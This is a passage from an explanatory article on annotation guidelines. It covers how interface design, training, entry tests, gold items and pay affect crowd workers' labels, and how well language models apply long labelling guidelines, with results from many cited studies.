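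The pop-ups may explain little of the improvement. Typing a name into a labelled box is much easier than retyping a sentence with tags, and the boxes also reminded workers which four labels to look for. Rothwell and colleagues did not record how often anyone opened a pop-up. The groups were also very small. If the 16 workers in the first group were all who passed, a failure rate of 11.1% means that two people failed.

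### Showing each worker part of the scheme

When a task has many labels, the requester can divide them among workers so each reads only some of the definitions. Stureborg, Dhingra and Yang (2023), in *Interface Design for Crowdsourcing Hierarchical Multi-Label Text Annotations*, tested this on 200 passages from anti-vaccination websites. The scheme had five broad concerns, such as "health risks" and "untrustworthy actors", and 19 narrower ones beneath them, such as "profit motives". A passage could have several labels.

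In the staged design, one worker ticked the broad concerns that applied. For each ticked concern, a worker then chose from the narrower labels under it, which meant knowing only a few definitions instead of 24.

The researchers scored workers with F1, which combines precision (the share of the labels workers assigned that were correct) and recall (the share of the correct labels that workers assigned).

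F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| What each worker saw | F1 of individual workers |
|---|---|
| All the narrow labels in one list | 0.46 |
| All the labels, arranged under the broad concerns | 0.52 |
| A random group of narrow labels | 0.34 |
| A group of related narrow labels | 0.50 |
| One broad concern and the labels beneath it | 0.47 |
| Staged: broad concerns first, then narrow labels where needed | 0.56 |

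Workers did far worse when definitions were grouped at random than when related ones were grouped together, although they had about the same number to read. Stureborg and colleagues suggest that related definitions help explain each other. For instance, a worker deciding whether a passage complains about poor research can choose better if she knows that too little research has its own label. Splitting guidelines into pieces can therefore remove information that workers need, even if each piece contains the complete rule for its own label.

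Staging also seems to have helped for a reason unrelated to reading. The first stage removed passages where a concern was absent, so 13% of the narrow labels that later workers considered were correct, compared with 3% without this filter. On the same passages and with the same screens, F1 was 0.57 with the filter and 0.50 without it. Workers may expect some labels to apply and tick too many when hardly any do.

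Showing workers less is not always better. When Stureborg and colleagues took the majority of three labels, they got the best results, an F1 of 0.70, by showing each worker the whole scheme arranged under the broad concerns. This design also avoids a first stage in which a worker who misses a concern can keep later workers from seeing the narrower labels under it.

That result comes from only seven workers, while 33 contributed to the staged design. Every design had the same total budget, so workers who saw everything also earned more, about 22 cents a passage compared with 10 cents in the staged design. And 24 labels are few enough for one person to learn, so Stureborg and colleagues think dividing the work may have more of an advantage with larger schemes.

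### Splitting a task changes the labels

Splitting a task across screens can change the labels even when every worker has the same rules. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 Prolific workers to one of five layouts. All of them took the same short tutorial, which defined hate speech and offensive language and gave examples of each, and they could reopen the definitions at any time. Nearly all of the 3,000 tweets were labelled by three workers under each layout.

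| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

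The single screen produced the fewest hate speech labels and the fewest offensive language labels. Workers could tick both boxes there, but some may have ticked one and moved on. Seeing the two categories together may also have made them think harder about the difference. In the last two layouts, workers applied each label less often when it came in the second round, possibly because they were tired. Kern and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

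The tweets labelled hateful also differed between layouts. Kern and colleagues took the majority label for each tweet under each layout and compared these labels across layouts. For hate speech, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.48 and 0.60. Not all of this disagreement comes from the layouts, since two groups of three workers would often disagree about hate speech even if they used identical screens.

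No layout was clearly the best. Kern and colleagues did not treat any set of labels as correct, so the extra tweets that workers labelled as hate speech on separate screens could be hate that others had missed or harmless tweets labelled wrongly. The layout also had a modest effect on models trained on the labels. Their accuracy at recognising hate speech, averaged over hateful and other tweets, ranged from 68% to 70% across layouts.

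Kern and colleagues suggest using several layouts within a project so that the labels do not all depend on one design. This makes sense for descriptive labelling, but a requester who wants one policy applied would do better to test the layouts on gold items and keep the most accurate one. She should also avoid changing the layout halfway through. Moving the two questions onto separate screens to make room for the rules could raise the share of tweets labelled hateful from 27% to 30%, even with the same tweets and rules.

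## Do training, tests and pay make workers learn the guidelines?

Requesters can also teach workers the rules before they start, or test them and turn away those who fail. Either can make the labels more accurate, but a test can do this just by screening out less accurate workers, even if nobody learns the rules from it.

Suppose 100 people apply to label pictures for the car company. Thirty have read the rule that wolves count, and they label wolves correctly 95% of the time. The other 70 skipped the rule and get 20% right. If everyone starts work, accuracy on wolves is 42.5%. An entry test with enough wolves in it would admit mostly the 30 readers and raise accuracy to about 95%. A tutorial that taught the rule to 50 of the other 70 would raise accuracy to only 80%, but all 100 could work. The test is the better choice if 30 workers are enough. If the company needs 100 workers and uses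 the test, it has to find more than 300 applicants.

### Which methods teach the rule?

In a tutorial, the worker labels practice items and learns after each one whether she was right and why. This teaches the rules that the practice items cover. Some tutorials make her correct a mistake before she can continue, but on a yes-or-no question she can do so by clicking the other button without reading the explanation.

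In an entry test, workers label items with known answers, and those who score below the pass mark are not accepted. The test selects people who already apply the rules, although some may read the guidelines because they expect a test. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) used such a test to pick the best Prolific workers for marking errors in computer-written texts such as weather forecasts.

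Gold items mixed into the work continue to screen workers after they have started. Workers also learn from these items if the platform reveals the correct answer afterwards, but they may then recognise the same item when it comes up again.

Accuracy bonuses and paid reading time give workers more reason to read the guidelines, but they don't help someone who has read a rule and misunderstood it.

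### Screening, training and bonuses compared

Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015) compared several of these methods on Mechanical Turk. They collected 68,000 labels by testing 34 combinations of method and task, with 40 workers each labelling 50 items per combination. In the first three tasks, workers estimated the number of people in a photograph, rated how positive or negative a tweet was, and picked the odd word out of a list.

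Some workers first had to pass a reading test by correctly answering four of five questions about a university-level paragraph. Others were trained in the task with explanations and examples, and had to label eight of ten practice items correctly. Some did both and some did neither. The researchers also offered half of the groups double pay for closely matching the majority's labels.

Screening and training both improved the labels. On the harder tasks, accuracy ranged from 55% to 80% without either and from 65% to 95% with them. The reading test contained nothing about tweets or odd words, so workers can't have learned the labelling rules from it. It must have worked by selecting better readers or more careful people.

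The effect of training is harder to interpret because workers who got fewer than eight practice items right could not go on to the real work. The 40 workers in each trained group had therefore both received instruction and passed a test. Measuring the effect of instruction alone would have required letting workers who failed the test continue.

Adam, summarizing the study for a university course in *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, points out two results that should worry requesters. Workers with at least 95% of their past work approved did worse on all three tasks than workers recruited without restrictions. Adding bonuses to screening or training also brought no significant improvement, and among workers who had neither, those offered a bonus did slightly worse than those who weren't.

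In the fourth and most subjective task, workers judged whether tweets about news events were credible. All of them had passed both the reading test and the training. Workers offered a bonus for matching the majority matched it more often than workers under other bonus schemes. But the groups did not differ significantly in how often they matched three librarians who served as experts. The bonus seems to have made workers agree more with one another without bringing them closer to the experts.

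A majority bonus can penalise workers for reading the guidelines. In one version of the dog experiment, most workers mislabelled the wolves, so a worker who knew the rule would have lost her bonus on those images. Requesters who want workers to learn a rule should base the bonus on gold items.

### A tutorial that workers could not skip

In *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction*, Liu, Soderland and colleagues (2016) developed a stricter form of training. Workers read sentences about people and places and marked whether each one gave a person's nationality or said where they were born, lived or died. The guidelines counted only what the sentence stated directly. If a sentence said that someone worked in a city, workers were not supposed to mark that the person lived there, even though they probably did.

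The procedure had three stages:

1. Workers read the definitions and labelled practice sentences. After a mistake they saw an explanation, and they could not continue until they had corrected every error.
2. They labelled five gold sentences, again with feedback. Anyone who got most of them wrong had to leave.
3. They labelled batches of 20 sentences. The second, fourth and eighth batches contained five hidden gold sentences each, without feedback, and workers had to stay at or above 80% on the last ten.

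Workers earned $0.50 per batch, plus $1 for finishing all ten batches. A link to the definitions stayed available throughout.

Liu and colleagues compared the results with labels an earlier team had collected for the same sentences. That team had used gold items and taken the majority of five labels.

| | Earlier team | With tutorial and screening |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.78 |
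| F1 | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Precision, the share of marked relations that were correct, improved much more than recall. This would fit with workers having learned the rule against guessing, because those who ignore it mark too many relations. But the tutorial and the screening were used together, so removing careless workers could also explain the gain. The two sets of labels also came from different projects, and two of the paper's authors judged which labels were correct in a sample of 200 sentences.

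Liu and colleagues say that without a tutorial and checks that workers have understood it, many poor workers pass later gold tests by chance. The earlier team's rules show how this can happen. Each set of 15 sentences contained two gold items. The team discarded a set if the worker got both wrong, and removed workers who failed on more than a third of their sets. On a yes-or-no task, someone guessing at random would get both gold items wrong only a quarter of the time, and so would usually stay.

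When the labels were better, a classifier also learned more from one label on each of many sentences than from the same total number of labels used to take a majority of three or more on each of fewer sentences. A requester could then skip the repeated labels and use some of the money saved to pay workers to take the tutorial.

### Gold items and borderline rules

Gold items are usually clear cases, so workers can pass without knowing the rules for borderline cases. Even if two of the last ten gold items are borderline, a worker can get both wrong and still meet an 80% pass mark.

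Lavee, Kotlerman and colleagues (2019), in *Crowd-sourcing annotation of complex NLU tasks*, asked workers which claims a speaker had made, explicitly or by implication, in a debate speech several minutes long. The gold items were claims on which experts had agreed unanimously, and workers had to get 75% right. The workers who passed still agreed with one another much less than the experts did (a kappa of 0.24 compared with 0.40), and they often missed implied claims.

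The size of that second problem is uncertain. Lavee and colleagues report that when most workers agreed on a label, it was negative 91% of the time, compared with 37% for the experts. But the experts' figure is inconsistent with the paper's other figures. The experts strongly agreed on 80% of all items and labelled only 20% of all items positive, so at least 75% of their strong agreements must have been negative.

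Some workers may also have learned to recognise the gold items, because the platform revealed the answers and sometimes showed the same item again. They could then have worked carefully only on those items. Only 86 of the 211 workers were reliable by the researchers' criteria, which included time spent and agreement with others.

Lavee and colleagues added a separate label for implied claims and gave detailed examples in the guidelines. They also handpicked a group that grew to 28 workers, paid them bonuses for quality and quantity, and switched to hidden gold items. Agreement rose to 0.45, slightly above the experts' level. But the researchers had chosen these workers partly because they agreed with others, so some of the increase came from the selection itself. The new label and examples may have helped too.

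Using borderline cases as gold items creates a different problem in a subjective task, because it raises agreement with the requester only by removing most of the workers who disagree with her. Suppose a test contains five posts, each of which 45% of careful people would label differently from the requester, and the pass mark is four out of five. If people's opinions on the five posts are independent, only 26% of careful workers will pass.

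Tests have a serious flaw in descriptive labelling, because the requester has no correct answer to check workers against when people reasonably disagree. She can still use clear cases to check that workers are paying attention.

In prescriptive labelling, a borderline gold item is fair if the guidelines include a rule that settles it. Liu and colleagues chose gold sentences that had a definite answer under the guidelines but that workers were likely to get wrong if they hadn't understood the criteria. A requester with a policy on hateful posts could likewise use a post that quotes a slur, as long as workers can read the rule on quoted slurs first.

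### One starter in seven

Strict entry tests can turn away most of the people who try them. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025), workers looked at AI-generated pictures of words with several meanings, such as "bark", and ticked the meanings each picture showed. Before labelling, they did five training tasks and then took an exam.

| Stage | People | Share of those who began |
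|---|---|---|
| Began training | 7,765 | 100% |
| Got at least three of five training tasks right and qualified for the exam | 6,477 | 83.4% |
| Finished the 21-task exam | 5,297 | 68.2% |
| Got at least 18 exam tasks right | 1,138 | 14.7% |

Only about one in seven of the people who started passed the exam, or about one in five of those who finished it. Kaskov and colleagues used the training partly as a test, to find people who could understand the instructions and use the interface.

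The training and exam tasks took about 160 hours if people worked at the 3.8 seconds per picture that workers later averaged, compared with about 460 hours for the labelling itself. People who never passed spent about 127 of those 160 hours. Beginners are probably slower, and the estimate leaves out the time they spent reading instructions.

Kaskov and colleagues say they paid workers fairly, including those they later blocked for getting a gold item wrong, but don't mention pay for the training or exam. If they didn't pay for those stages, the people who failed put in most of the unpaid time and got nothing in return. Paying $1 (five minutes at $12 an hour) to each of the 7,765 people who started would have added less than two cents to the cost of each of the 438,667 labels.

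Workers who passed the exam could still be removed later. About one task in ten was a gold item, and 455 workers lost access for failing these. If a single mistake was enough, as the paper's description suggests, a worker who gets 98% of gold items right would have a one-in-three chance of being blocked within 200 tasks, the daily limit.

The exam used tasks with unambiguous answers, but the real pictures were often less clear. One picture for "bark" showed a catlike animal emerging from the bark of a tree. The animal might make someone think of a barking dog, even though cats don't bark, and the researchers call this a hard case. For 9% of the pictures, even nine workers could not reach the required level of agreement. The exam could select people who were good at clear cases, but it could not teach them how to handle unclear ones.

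### Bonuses and pay for reading

An accuracy bonus may be too small to make up for the time spent reading. In the earlier wage example, a worker earns $4 for 40 items and needs about 21 minutes to read the guidelines. If the requester doubles her pay for accurate work, she earns $8 for 41 minutes, or about $11.75 an hour, which is slightly less than the $12 an hour she would earn by skipping the guidelines and the bonus. On a job with 400 items, she would earn almost $22 an hour by reading the guidelines and getting the bonus, so the same offer would give her a much stronger reason to read them.

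This assumes that a worker who skims loses the bonus. If the gold items are all clear cases, she can skip the guidelines and still collect it. Workers surveyed by Huang and colleagues had mixed views on bonuses, and very high pay can attract spammers. Lavee and colleagues suspected that their pay of $0.50 per speech had attracted people who were not prepared to work carefully.

Paying for the 21 minutes directly would cost about $4.20 per worker at $12 an hour. That would roughly double the cost of a 40-item job but add only 2% to the cost of a 2,000-item job. It would also give the requester, who decides how long the guidelines are, a financial reason to shorten them or to give each worker more items.

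Neither Mitra and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested paid reading on its own. Some workers would probably take the money and do something else instead of reading, as many already do when a task has a minimum time. A short test on the borderline rules would discourage this, and the requester could pay for the reading and the test whether or not the worker passes.

### Better guidelines or another round of checking

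Requesters can also have someone else check the finished labels. Labelling companies often do this routinely, with one employee reviewing another's work. *Quality Assured* (Rädsch et al., 2024) compared the benefit of such checks with that of better guidelines, using 57,648 images with outlined objects. The images came from 924 workers and 34 checkers at four labelling companies and Mechanical Turk.

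The companies' internal checking improved the labels only marginally, if at all, while better guidelines improved them substantially. Raedsch (2026), whose doctoral dissertation *From Annotation to Validation* includes this work, concludes that when resources are limited, money is better spent on guidelines than on added checking.

A checker who uses the same guidelines may miss the same rule, which could be one reason for the result. If the guidelines don't mention wolves, both the worker and the checker have to guess. Better guidelines can prevent the same mistake across all images, whereas a checker has to notice it each time.

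The finding comes from surgical images, where workers outline objects they can see, and it covers only the checking these companies did. A checker who knows the requester's policy well might help more with labelling hateful posts. Extra text alone had not helped in the earlier surgical experiment, so "better" did not simply mean longer.

Checking was also more useful for some images than for others, so the dissertation recommends checking only those likely to benefit. A requester could use the money this saves to add pictures of the cases workers keep getting wrong.

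## Do language models used as labellers remove the limit on length?

A requester can give the guidelines to a language model instead of to workers. In theory, the requester then no longer has to choose between covering borderline cases and keeping the guidelines short. A model processes the full text for every item and is not paid piece rates, so adding a rule for another borderline case should cost almost nothing.

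Long guidelines are cheap for a model to read. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* gives the price of the model DeepSeek-V3.1 as $0.26 per million input tokens, if most of the input repeats from one request to the next. A token is roughly three quarters of a word. At that price, 5,000 words of guidelines add about 0.17 cents per item, and another 125-word rule adds about four cents per 1,000 items. On a job of 2,000 items, having the model read the guidelines 2,000 times costs about $3.50, slightly less than paying one worker $12 an hour to read them once.

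Cheap reading only helps if the model then applies the rules.

### Guidelines written for people

*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) compares three prompts for models that mark diseases, chemicals and other terms in medical abstracts. The minimal prompt listed only the labels and the output format, the second contained the original guidelines that human labellers had used, and the third contained guidelines that a model had revised after seeing the errors on ten labelled abstracts. The table gives F1 on 100 other abstracts per dataset, where a mark counted as correct only if both the words and the label matched exactly.

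| Dataset | Model | Minimal prompt | Original guidelines | Refined guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| NCBI Disease | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| NCBI Disease | DeepSeek | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| BC5CDR | GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| BC5CDR | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| BC5CDR | DeepSeek | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

On a third dataset, BioRED, the original guidelines raised F1 by between 0.02 and 0.08.

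The gains were much larger on NCBI Disease, probably because its labels are hard to guess. It has separate labels for specific diseases, classes of disease, disease names that modify another word, and combinations such as "breast and ovarian cancer". BC5CDR only has labels for chemicals and diseases, which a model mostly recognises without help. Workers judging wheelchair access likewise gained most from the rule they could not have guessed.

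The refined guidelines added little. In each round, the model took the most common kind of error in the ten abstracts and wrote a rule to prevent it. GPT-5's first rule for NCBI Disease dealt with conditions in lists, such as "microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature". The rule cut the targeted errors from seven to one and fixed five errors of another kind, but it introduced some false marks. The process stopped after one to five rounds, when a new rule brought no improvement. Ten abstracts contain few rare cases, so a larger sample might have produced more useful rules.

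Models also did better when they reasoned more before answering. With the original guidelines, the reasoning version beat the non-reasoning one by 0.01 to 0.26 in all nine comparisons. Having the guidelines in the prompt is evidently not enough, since the model still has to work out which rule fits the item.

### How many rules can a model follow?

Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews experiments on how models perform as the number of instructions increases. One of them, the 2025 benchmark IFScale, asked models to write a business report that included up to 500 given words, with one instruction per word. The best of 20 models followed 68% of 500 instructions, and most failures were omissions. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) rescored the reports from 24 model configurations. The configurations all followed at least 92% of ten instructions, but between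 7% and 69% of 500.

Those models, which included o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested newer models in July 2026 by asking for a short essay that obeyed 10 to 160 rules, mostly about words to include or avoid. The table shows the share of essays that broke no rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
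| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Labelling is easier than this test, because every rule applied to every essay, while a post about refugees may need only one rule out of 40. If the rules were equally hard and the failures independent, Sonnet 5's 23.8% would mean that it followed each of the 40 rules about 96.5% of the time (0.965⁴⁰ ≈ 0.24). With ten rules, the same calculation gives 99.4%. So the model follows each rule less reliably when the list is longer, but a labeller that needs only one of the 40 rules would fail on a few percent of items, not on three quarters.

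Kutomanov's own experiment is closer to labelling, because each rule applied only where a particular word appeared. GPT-4o mini had to replace words in a meaningless text according to a list. It made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to 37 or 38 rules, but with only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so current models can presumably handle many more.

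*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) points out that a model gives no sign when it drops an instruction. Rewriting the prompt recovered some of the loss for smaller models but was unnecessary for the strongest ones. Moving the most important rule to the top may not help. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that Claude and Gemini models were more likely to follow rules near the end of a list, while some other models showed a different pattern.

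Length seems to matter less than the number of rules. In a second experiment, Eliav put an invented encyclopedia into the prompt and asked for single facts from it. All five models answered at least 98% of the questions correctly with up to about 64,000 tokens of text. Google's 182-page manual would be slightly longer than that at 300 words a page. With twice as much text, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 38% when the text had no formatting, but scored at least 82% in the other three formats.

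But each question named the thing to look up, whereas a hateful post seldom contains the words of the rule it breaks. Kutomanov cites a test, NoLiMa, in which the question and the relevant passage shared no wording. With 32,000 tokens of text, 11 of 13 models scored less than half as well as they did on short texts. These were older models such as GPT-4o, so the drop may be smaller now. Workers also have difficulty finding a rule in a manual when the post doesn't share its wording.

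### Overlooking a rule or keeping the ordinary meaning

Suppose a model labels a picture of a wolf "no" although the car company's guidelines count wolves as dogs. It may have missed the rule among many others, or it may have taken the rule into account and still applied the ordinary meaning of "dog". The requester can check which by giving the model the same picture with only the wolf rule. If the label changes to "yes", shorter guidelines would probably help. If it stays at "no", cutting the other rules won't help, and she needs a different label name, more examples or another model.

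Categories such as "toxic" are especially prone to the second problem, because models have seen so many definitions of them in training. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, had nine models label posts and comments from datasets that define toxicity differently, at first giving them only the category's name. Insulting a teammate in an online game may be toxic under a gaming company's definition but not under one that requires an attack on a protected group. Adding the right definition, examples or an automatically improved prompt corrected only 34.8% of the models' errors, and errors made with high confidence were especially persistent.

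Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the datasets' own labels, which no prompt could correct. When the models received a definition from the wrong dataset, their labels moved towards it, but their stated confidence did not fall. A requester therefore can't find misapplied definitions by looking for items with low stated confidence.

She can do better by asking the model to define "toxic" before she chooses it as a labeller. On a given dataset, models whose own definition was closer to the dataset's tended to label more accurately (a partial correlation of 0.41). All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and none was a leading reasoning model.

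*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tests models on news reports about political conflict, where the labelling rules are less familiar. Under its guidelines, a prisoner who announces a hunger strike is making a threat, one who stages it is protesting, and one who ends it is yielding. A model that relies only on the words "hunger strike" will give all three the same label and get two wrong. Four small open models averaged an F1 of 0.457 when given only the names of 15 categories, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with examples and rules for categories that are easy to confuse.

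More detail therefore helped, although some small models in the Cold War study had done worse with it. But reversing the order of the entries in the most detailed version changed 21.2% of the labels. Accuracy hardly changed (61.9% before and 62.5% after), so a requester who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the effect of the order.

He and colleagues also attached the category names to the wrong definitions, so the definition of a protest appeared under "mobilize". The models then did very badly, with an F1 of 0.081 under the detailed guidelines. The prompts still used some of the original names elsewhere, which gave the models contradictory instructions, so the low score doesn't establish that they were following the names and ignoring the definitions.

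Giving the model only the parts of the guidelines that seemed relevant to each report produced an F1 of 0.588, compared with 0.633 for the full text. On a simpler task with two categories, the selected parts did slightly better than the full text. The software that selects the passages can miss the right rule, just as a program that shows rules to workers can.

### Production guidelines with five labels per item

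Most of these tests treat one label per item as correct, but *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* introduces a benchmark, ANT-A, that keeps five people's labels for each of 1,500 items in seven tasks. The guidelines come from real labelling work. Ten professional labellers first tried about 50 items per task, and the researchers revised the guidelines to answer their questions.

Borderline cases remained, such as a payment to the "Leisure Tea House" in a task that involved sorting payments into categories. The guidelines put beverages under food and dining, and bars and card rooms under culture and leisure. Three people chose food and dining, and two chose culture and leisure.

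The benchmark accepts a model's label if at least two of the five people chose it, so it would accept either answer for the tea house. The table compares people with a model that received the guidelines and with a system of several models that also learned from 200 labelled items per task.

| Task | Length of guidelines (characters) | People | Model with guidelines | System that also learned from labels |
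|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching images to search text | 3,907 | 96.9% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| Privacy of disease information | 4,499 | 93.9% | 91.8% | 93.5% |
| Extracting medical terms | 4,624 | 82.8% | 16.1% | 35.9% |
| Sorting poster images | 7,668 | 83.5% | 40.2% | 60.8% |
| Sorting payments | 9,236 | 94.7% | 79.8% | 92.6% |
| Judging whether an image is identifiable | 12,487 | 94.1% | 49.1% | 86.4% |
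| Sorting social media texts | 27,529 | 76.8% | 54.2% | 65.0% |

The scoring favours people somewhat, since a person's label counts if just one of the other four people agrees with it, while a model's label needs two people to agree. But that can't explain gaps of 40 points. The length of the guidelines can't explain them either, since the model did worst on one of the shorter sets. Extracting medical terms is a hard test, and a more lenient measure puts the model at 73 and people at 82.

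The system that learned from labels narrowed the gap with people by writing rules that the guidelines lacked. For example, the basic version labelled a payment to a "Convenience Retail Store" as a transfer because the receipt was titled "Personal Transfer Receipt", while people had agreed on daily necessities. The system learned to prioritise merchant names that identify the type of business. On average it reached 74.7%, compared with 59.9% for the model with guidelines alone and 88.9% for people.

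The paper also reports that the system came within two points of human consistency. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers calculated the score by adding the system to the five people as a sixth labeller. Ten of the 15 pairs of labellers then consist only of people, so the score can stay high even if the system does badly. The system used DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-VL, and stronger models are now available.

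### When the guidelines are at fault

A model's mistakes can also come from a badly written rule. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) propose an audit to identify the cause. It uses the model's results to find the categories where errors are most common, and then a person reads five to ten items for each pattern of error. The reader decides whether the model broke a clear rule, the rule was defective, the supposedly correct label was wrong, or the case needs a new decision about what the category should cover. Only defective rules lead to a revision.

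Tai and Li tried this on 12-category guidelines for reports of political violence in Pakistan, with Llama-3.3-70B as the labeller. Two entries were defective. "Other" covered whatever did not fit elsewhere, but its entry did not specify when to use it. "Assassination" required deliberate targeting, but a note under it included any body found with bullet wounds, so the model labelled unexplained killings as assassinations. Tai and Li rewrote "Other" first and then added the targeting condition to the note. On the sample they had used to find the defects, F1 for "Other" rose from 0.40 to 0.49 after the first change and to 0.57 after the second.

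On 1,045 new reports, the two changes together raised F1 for "Other" from 0.43 to 0.54. F1 for "Riot" also rose, from 0.73 to 0.77, although nobody had edited its entry. The average over all categories hardly changed. The model also did poorly on government attacks on civilians. The reviewers left that rule alone because they found that nearly identical reports had different "correct" labels, so rewriting it could have raised the score only by making the model reproduce those inconsistent labels.

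The second set of guidelines covered politicians' statements about European Union summits. One passage classed statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do as merely descriptive, while another allowed credit claims to be about future actions. Resolving the conflict raised average F1 on new statements from 0.65 to 0.68.

A revision that helps one model may not help another. The changes to the Pakistan guidelines also improved the labels of a second model, Gemma-4-31B, but the change to the summit guidelines did not produce similar gains for it. Another rule, written for Gemma, raised Gemma's F1 on one category by 0.044 but lowered Llama's average by 0.035. A requester who switches models should therefore test her guidelines again, and may have to remove rules that the earlier model needed.

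### Who still has to know the guidelines?

The summit guidelines also show how much a written text can leave out. Their original coders reached an agreement of 0.78 after several rounds of training. Tai and Li cite a later study in which independent coders worked from the published text and reached only about 0.43. The first team had probably settled many cases in discussion without writing them down. A model has no access to those discussions, so the requester has to put the rulings into the prompt. Guidelines for models may therefore need to be longer than those for a trained team.

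Somebody also has to decide the disputed cases. If the requester has never decided whether the tea house is a restaurant or a leisure venue, no model can work it out from the guidelines. Disagreement between models can only help to find such cases.

Finally, people have to check samples of the model's work. A small sample can miss a rare borderline case, just as a small pilot can. If 2% of posts quote a slur to condemn it, a random sample of 200 posts has a 98% chance of including at least one. The checkers also have to know the guidelines, because a checker who misses the same rule as the model will approve its mistakes.

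A requester who uses a model therefore still needs careful readers, but far fewer of them. At $12 an hour, paying three checkers to spend 21 minutes on the guidelines costs under $13, compared with $210 for 50 workers. The requester can afford to let three people read slowly, ask questions and take a test.

### Workers who see the model's answer

Checking becomes less reliable if people see the model's label before forming their own view. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* tested this with 410 workers on a subjective task, mainly using 200 quotations from conversations about COVID-19 in New York. Workers chose from 20 labels for themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some saw no suggestions, and others saw GPT-4's suggested labels, either as text or already highlighted on the screen.

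Workers took longer with the suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quotation compared with 54 seconds without them, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident but did no better on the questions that tested their understanding.

The labels that at least three of five workers chose overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% on average when workers saw no suggestions, and by 81% to 87% when they did. One theme, basing decisions on data, went from four quotations to 19, which would change a researcher's conclusions about why people got vaccinated. Workers found the suggestions about as helpful whether or not they were told that they came from AI.

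The suggestions also made the labels unfit for testing the model. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from workers who had not seen its answers and 0.79 against labels from those who had, although its own labels were the same in both comparisons. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* can't show that the workers' judgements got worse, because a subjective task has no answer key, and some workers may have noticed a theme they would otherwise have missed. But the labels no longer recorded the workers' own opinions, as descriptive labels are meant to.

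A model's suggestions can save time when much of the work is mechanical. In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025), 18 university volunteers divided videos into segments and marked any that showed a crime or accident. For 13 of them, starting from a model's segments cut the time by 35%. Adjusting an existing segment takes less effort than drawing one, but a worker choosing a theme for a quotation still has to read all of it. Gutiérrez and colleagues warn that here too people's labels may shift towards the model's, and that agreement can rise while the labels become less valid.

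A requester can avoid the problem by having checkers label a random sample before they see the model's answers, then look up the rule wherever their labels differ from the model's. This takes longer than approving the model's answers, but a few hundred items are enough to reveal most of the common mistakes.
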